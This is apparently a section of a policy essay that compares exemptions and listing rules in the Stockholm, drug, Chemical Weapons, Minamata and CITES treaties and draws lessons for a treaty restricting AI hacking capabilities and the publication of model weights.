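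The exemption has also shrunk. *DDT* (2025), an article in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, reports that only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used the insecticide in 2023, and that a global phase-out is within reach because there are now more alternatives. The Stockholm Convention's register shows that Madagascar and the Marshall Islands withdrew their names that year. According to IISD, the convention's expert group on DDT still sees a need for the insecticide in some places but wants countries to limit indoor spraying to the most suitable situations.

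### The review of social and economic effects

Negotiators settled the DDT exemption before the convention existed. For chemicals that parties have proposed since, the review committee looks for harms from listing in its second document, which covers risk management. The convention's Annex F lists what the committee should consider, including the cost and feasibility of controls, the availability of alternatives, and the positive and negative effects of controls on health, farming, wildlife and the economy.

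Including positive effects answers Rascoff and Revesz's complaint that analysts count only the accidental harms of regulation. The committee considers these effects only after it has judged the danger, so an industry can't use its own costs to dispute the toxicology. The costs can still change the remedy, for instance by leading the committee to recommend a restriction with exemptions instead of a ban. These exemptions can be extensive, as with the many time-limited ones for chlorpyrifos.

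An AI treaty could adopt most of Annex F with few changes, but the evidence would be hard to get. A government that wants to keep a pesticide can say which crops need it and what farmers would spray instead, because farmers have used it for years. If the parties listed a hacking capability early, few hospitals would have used it, and the committee would have to rely on trials or on information from the companies that sell it.

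### Why ketamine stayed off the schedules

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people take for pleasure. Surgeons in poor countries and war zones depend on it because patients usually keep breathing on their own, so surgery requires little equipment. China proposed that the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs place it in Schedule I of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, the strictest category. In March 2015, after hearing objections, China instead asked for Schedule IV, the mildest. The commission put off the decision and asked the WHO for more information, according to the AVMA's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine*.

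The Global Drug Policy Observatory's *The ketamine controversy, continued* explains that the 1971 convention allows a substance to be listed only after a careful weighing of its harmful and addictive properties against its medical usefulness. In December 2015, for the fourth time since 2006, WHO advised against controlling ketamine (WHO 2015). Its experts found that ketamine abuse was not a global public health threat, and that control could limit access to the only anaesthetic and painkiller available in large parts of the developing world.

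Doctors objected to placing ketamine in Schedule IV even though that schedule permits medical use. The head pharmacist of the International Committee of the Red Cross told HuffPost's *Ketamine* that "any level of scheduling" would put supplies of good-quality ketamine at risk. A listing brings licences, records and inspections, and national officials may add stricter rules. Morphine offers some support for this concern. The 1961 drug convention permits its medical use, yet hospitals in many poor countries have little or none. Poverty and doctors' fear of addiction also contribute to the shortage.

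Because ketamine stayed off the schedules, nobody can measure how many surgical operations a listing would have prevented. The experts found it plausible enough that a listing would prevent some, and they also had to consider what would happen without one. Countries with a ketamine problem could still control the drug at home. Domestic control would offer less protection against AI hacking tools, since a country can ban them and still be attacked from abroad.

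The case also exposed a gap in the convention. The UN's lawyers advised that the commission could list a substance even if the WHO recommended against it. The Global Drug Policy Observatory called their argument confusing and questionable, because the convention makes the WHO's assessment "determinative" on medical and scientific matters. An AI treaty should state whether the parties may list a capability even if the treaty's experts find that listing it would do more damage to defenders than to attackers.

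### Nerve agents, shellfish poison and the one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention aims to abolish chemical weapons, but it does not ban all work with them. People who design gas masks, detectors and antidotes have to test them against the real poisons. Schedule 1 of the convention lists chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which make effective weapons and have few peaceful uses. The convention lets countries have these chemicals for research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes, and for work aimed directly at protecting people from toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.

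The amounts must be no larger than the purpose justifies, and a country may acquire at most one tonne of these chemicals in total per year. It may send them only to another member, which may not pass them on, and both governments must notify the treaty's secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer. A tonne of nerve agent could in theory kill millions of people, so the limit does little against terrorism. It mainly prevents an army from building a stockpile under the guise of research.

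The 30-day rule soon caused problems for medicine. Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1, but it also builds up naturally in shellfish and can stop people who eat them from breathing. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it for diagnosis and testing, sometimes quickly. In 1999, two years after the convention took effect, the parties added a paragraph that lets governments give notice as late as the moment of transfer when 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin is sent for medical or diagnostic purposes. The benefit is hard to measure because laboratories do not record the tests that a delay would have prevented.

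National rules can bring back some of the delay. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires 45 days' notice before an import of a Schedule 1 chemical, or three days' notice for small medical imports of saxitoxin. It also forbids those it regulates from producing Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, which the treaty allows. In Britain, anyone who possesses a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, and officials were still adjusting how the rules apply to certain samples 28 years after the convention took effect. Guidance from the UK government (2025) exempts samples such as clothing or soil with no visible contamination, if people need them for legitimate medical, analytical or research purposes or intend to destroy them.

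The permission for protective work also covers chemicals that the parties add later. When they added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, a year after the attack in Salisbury, England, they did not have to negotiate a new exemption for antidote research. A standing exemption for defensive work would be useful in an AI schedule too, because the parties would otherwise have to argue about exemptions for hospitals and power companies at every listing.

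### Mercury in vaccines

The Minamata Convention of 2013 restricts mercury largely by listing products that contain it, such as batteries, lamps and cosmetics. The list, Annex A, expressly excludes vaccines preserved with thiomersal, a mercury compound known as thimerosal in the United States. Thiomersal stops germs from growing in vials that hold several doses. These vials cost less per dose and take up less refrigerator space than single-dose vials, so a ban could have reduced the number of children vaccinated in poor countries. Large studies have found no link between thiomersal and autism.

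An earlier American precaution shows how such a restriction can go wrong. In 1999 health authorities and paediatricians asked manufacturers to remove thiomersal from childhood vaccines, though they had no evidence of harm. Some hospitals responded by suspending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns, including babies at high risk, which the authorities had not asked them to do.

In November 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., challenged the exclusion in a video address to the parties. He said that the United States was eliminating thimerosal from vaccines and called on other countries and the convention to reconsider. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the decision that followed on Annex A added dental amalgam, the mercury filling. It did not remove the exclusion for vaccines.

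Thiomersal's exclusion is secure partly because it has no expiry date, so opponents have to persuade the other parties to amend the annex. Permanent protection makes sense when the evidence of benefit is strong and unlikely to change. It would be risky for an AI tool if the balance between its uses in attack and defence might shift within a year.

### The rush before a listing takes effect

A listing can do harm before it takes effect, because traders who learn of the proposal may hurry to sell. In 2007 Rivalan and co-authors found that trade in wild species rose between a proposal to tighten their CITES listing and the date the change came into force. *Towards informed and multi-faceted wildlife trade interventions* (Challender, Harrop and MacMillan, 2015) cites that work as evidence that changes to listings can stimulate trade and hurt the species they are meant to protect.

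An approaching trade ban may have harmed Kleinmann's tortoise by setting off a rush of sales. The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?* reports that people legally traded about 2,800 of the tortoises in 1994, the year before the ban, which was half the estimated number of adults. The figures do not prove that the coming ban caused the rush, because sales may already have been rising, which would have been a good reason to propose the ban.

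Some bans have also raised prices. The price of rhino horn rose tenfold in the two years after a 1977 ban, and poaching increased. Challender and colleagues report that black rhinos disappeared from at least 18 countries, apparently because the profits were so high.

Other evidence is more favourable to listing. *Wildlife Trade Policy and the Decline of Wildlife* (2020) compared population counts with the dates of CITES listings and found that populations grew by 20 per cent after listing, mainly in countries with thorough enforcement. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, the version that Heid and Márquez-Ramos published in 2023 found gains in strictly enforcing countries of 22 per cent after six to ten years and 66 per cent after 20. A study reported by Emory University (2022) compared 61 mammals and reptiles under trade bans with thousands of others and found mixed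 results. The rush is therefore a reason to change how listings take effect, but hardly to stop listing.

CITES does little to account for the harms of listing. Under its criteria, parties that are uncertain should act in the best interest of a species and take measures proportionate to the risk, but no one is required to study the market. Of 17 proposals awaiting a vote in 2019, only one contained a detailed analysis of trade. The treaty's secretariat replied that collecting that much data for every threatened species would take too much time and money. That is a fair point about 38,000 species, but it leaves CITES open to Sunstein's criticism, since its precaution seems to give clear guidance partly because nobody has to consider the harm a ban might do.

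Some conservationists would go further and allow trade in a species only if someone has shown that the trade is sustainable, which resembles the strong principle. The Oxford Martin School's *Reverse approach is not a silver bullet* (2026) concluded that this change would not by itself solve many of the present system's problems.

For AI, the obvious risk is a rush to publish model weights before a ban on publishing them takes effect. That interval could be long, since the Stockholm listings of May 2025 took about nineteen months to bind parties by default. The rush could do more lasting damage than a rush to sell tortoises, because a published model stays available to everyone. In the software example, suppose a full listing averts a loss of 50 if nobody publishes such a model during the interval, but nothing if somebody does. A 40 per cent chance of publication would reduce the expected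 loss averted to 30 and raise the break-even probability from 20 to 33 per cent.

A provisional listing that began on the day of the proposal would close the interval. But a government could then freeze a foreign company's product just by proposing to list it. The parties could instead start the freeze when the expert committee accepts the proposal at its first screening. They could keep the proposal confidential until then, though leaks would be likely.

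### Exemptions that became loopholes

An exemption becomes a loophole when people use it for something other than the need that justified it, or keep it after the need has passed. Alongside the malaria clause, Annex B of the Stockholm Convention had an exemption that let factories keep making DDT as a raw material for another pesticide, dicofol. Researchers in China later found a good deal of leftover DDT in commercial dicofol, so farmers were still spraying DDT on their crops. The parties listed dicofol in 2019.

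The mercury treaty has had similar trouble. It lets small-scale gold miners keep using mercury because millions of poor people depend on the work, but this mining is now the largest human source of mercury pollution in the air. *Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury*, from IPEN, a network of campaign groups, calls for ending this permission by 2032.

Deadlines have worked better, though not perfectly. At the meeting in November 2025, Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for five more years of exemptions for certain products. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that several delegates doubted the requests met the treaty's requirements, but the conference granted them. All the other exemptions from the 2020 phase-out dates were to expire at the end of 2025, and nobody can ask for them again.

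A dispute over plastics at the same meeting shows a worse design, in which an exemption lasts until everyone agrees it is unnecessary, so its users can veto its end. Some factories use mercury to make vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC. They must stop within five years after the conference decides that mercury-free methods are technically and economically feasible. The European Union, Norway and the United States proposed such a decision and many countries agreed, but one party would not accept the evidence and asked instead for a report on how to judge feasibility. Others opposed the report because the treaty does not call for one. The conference postponed the question to its next meeting.

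The number of DDT users fell to three, although its exemption looks even easier to abuse on paper, since each government judges for itself whether it has an alternative. The number probably fell because DDT is old and cheap, and few people gain from spraying more of it than they need, whereas vinyl chloride supports a large industry. A defensive exemption for AI hacking tools would be more like the one for vinyl chloride, because companies could sell the tools at a high price and intelligence agencies would value them for attack. The drafters should therefore expect many false claims of defensive need.

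Wildlife traders have exploited exemptions by mixing legal and illegal goods. The Wire Science notes that before China banned its domestic ivory trade in 2017, shops sold legal and illegal ivory side by side, and buyers could not easily tell them apart. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with software flaws. They could not tell from a report of a flaw whether a licensed system or a stolen copy had found it, so they would need records of what each licensed system had done.

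### Chemicals run out, but models do not

Treaties can exempt small amounts of a chemical because the harm it can do depends on the amount. Five milligrams of saxitoxin might kill a few people at most, and a laboratory that has used its supply must order more. Running a model does not use up its weights, so one copy can run as often as its owner's chips allow, and anyone who steals it can make more copies.

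The closest equivalent to a measured dose is access through a developer's online service, where the operator can count requests and stop them. Treaty drafters could copy the saxitoxin rule for this kind of access and let a hospital under attack use a listed system immediately, with notice at the time instead of an application beforehand. Limiting what the system can reach, for example by confining it to the hospital's own network, would be safer than limiting how many minutes it runs, because even a short run might find a flaw in software that millions of people use. It would also be safer to require the operator to report any flaw the system finds to whoever maintains the software.

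The uses of a chemical are also easier to separate than those of an AI model. An inspector can see whether workers are spraying a bedroom wall or a cotton field, and can tell a vaccine vial from a thermometer. People may use the same AI model to repair a hospital's software or to break into a bank, and only the operator's records would show the difference. A listing that follows the mercury treaty and names particular products, such as services that break into computers without their owners' consent, would spare most other uses. But it would do little about published model weights, because anyone could use them to build the forbidden service.

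The treaties' timetables would also need to change. A review every three years suits insecticides, but open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in October 2026, so an exemption or restriction based on that gap could be out of date before the first review. Experts would have to repeat their tests every few months, and the parties would have to let a technical body adjust the terms of an exemption between conferences.

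That body would have to know what defenders need and have nothing to sell them. The DDT rule relies on the WHO's guidance, and the ketamine decision depended on its advice. AI has no comparable body. The companies that build the models know most about them but would profit from generous exemptions. The British and American government institutes that test models are more independent, but other parties may suspect them of protecting their own countries' industries. A treaty could appoint testers from several countries and publish their findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
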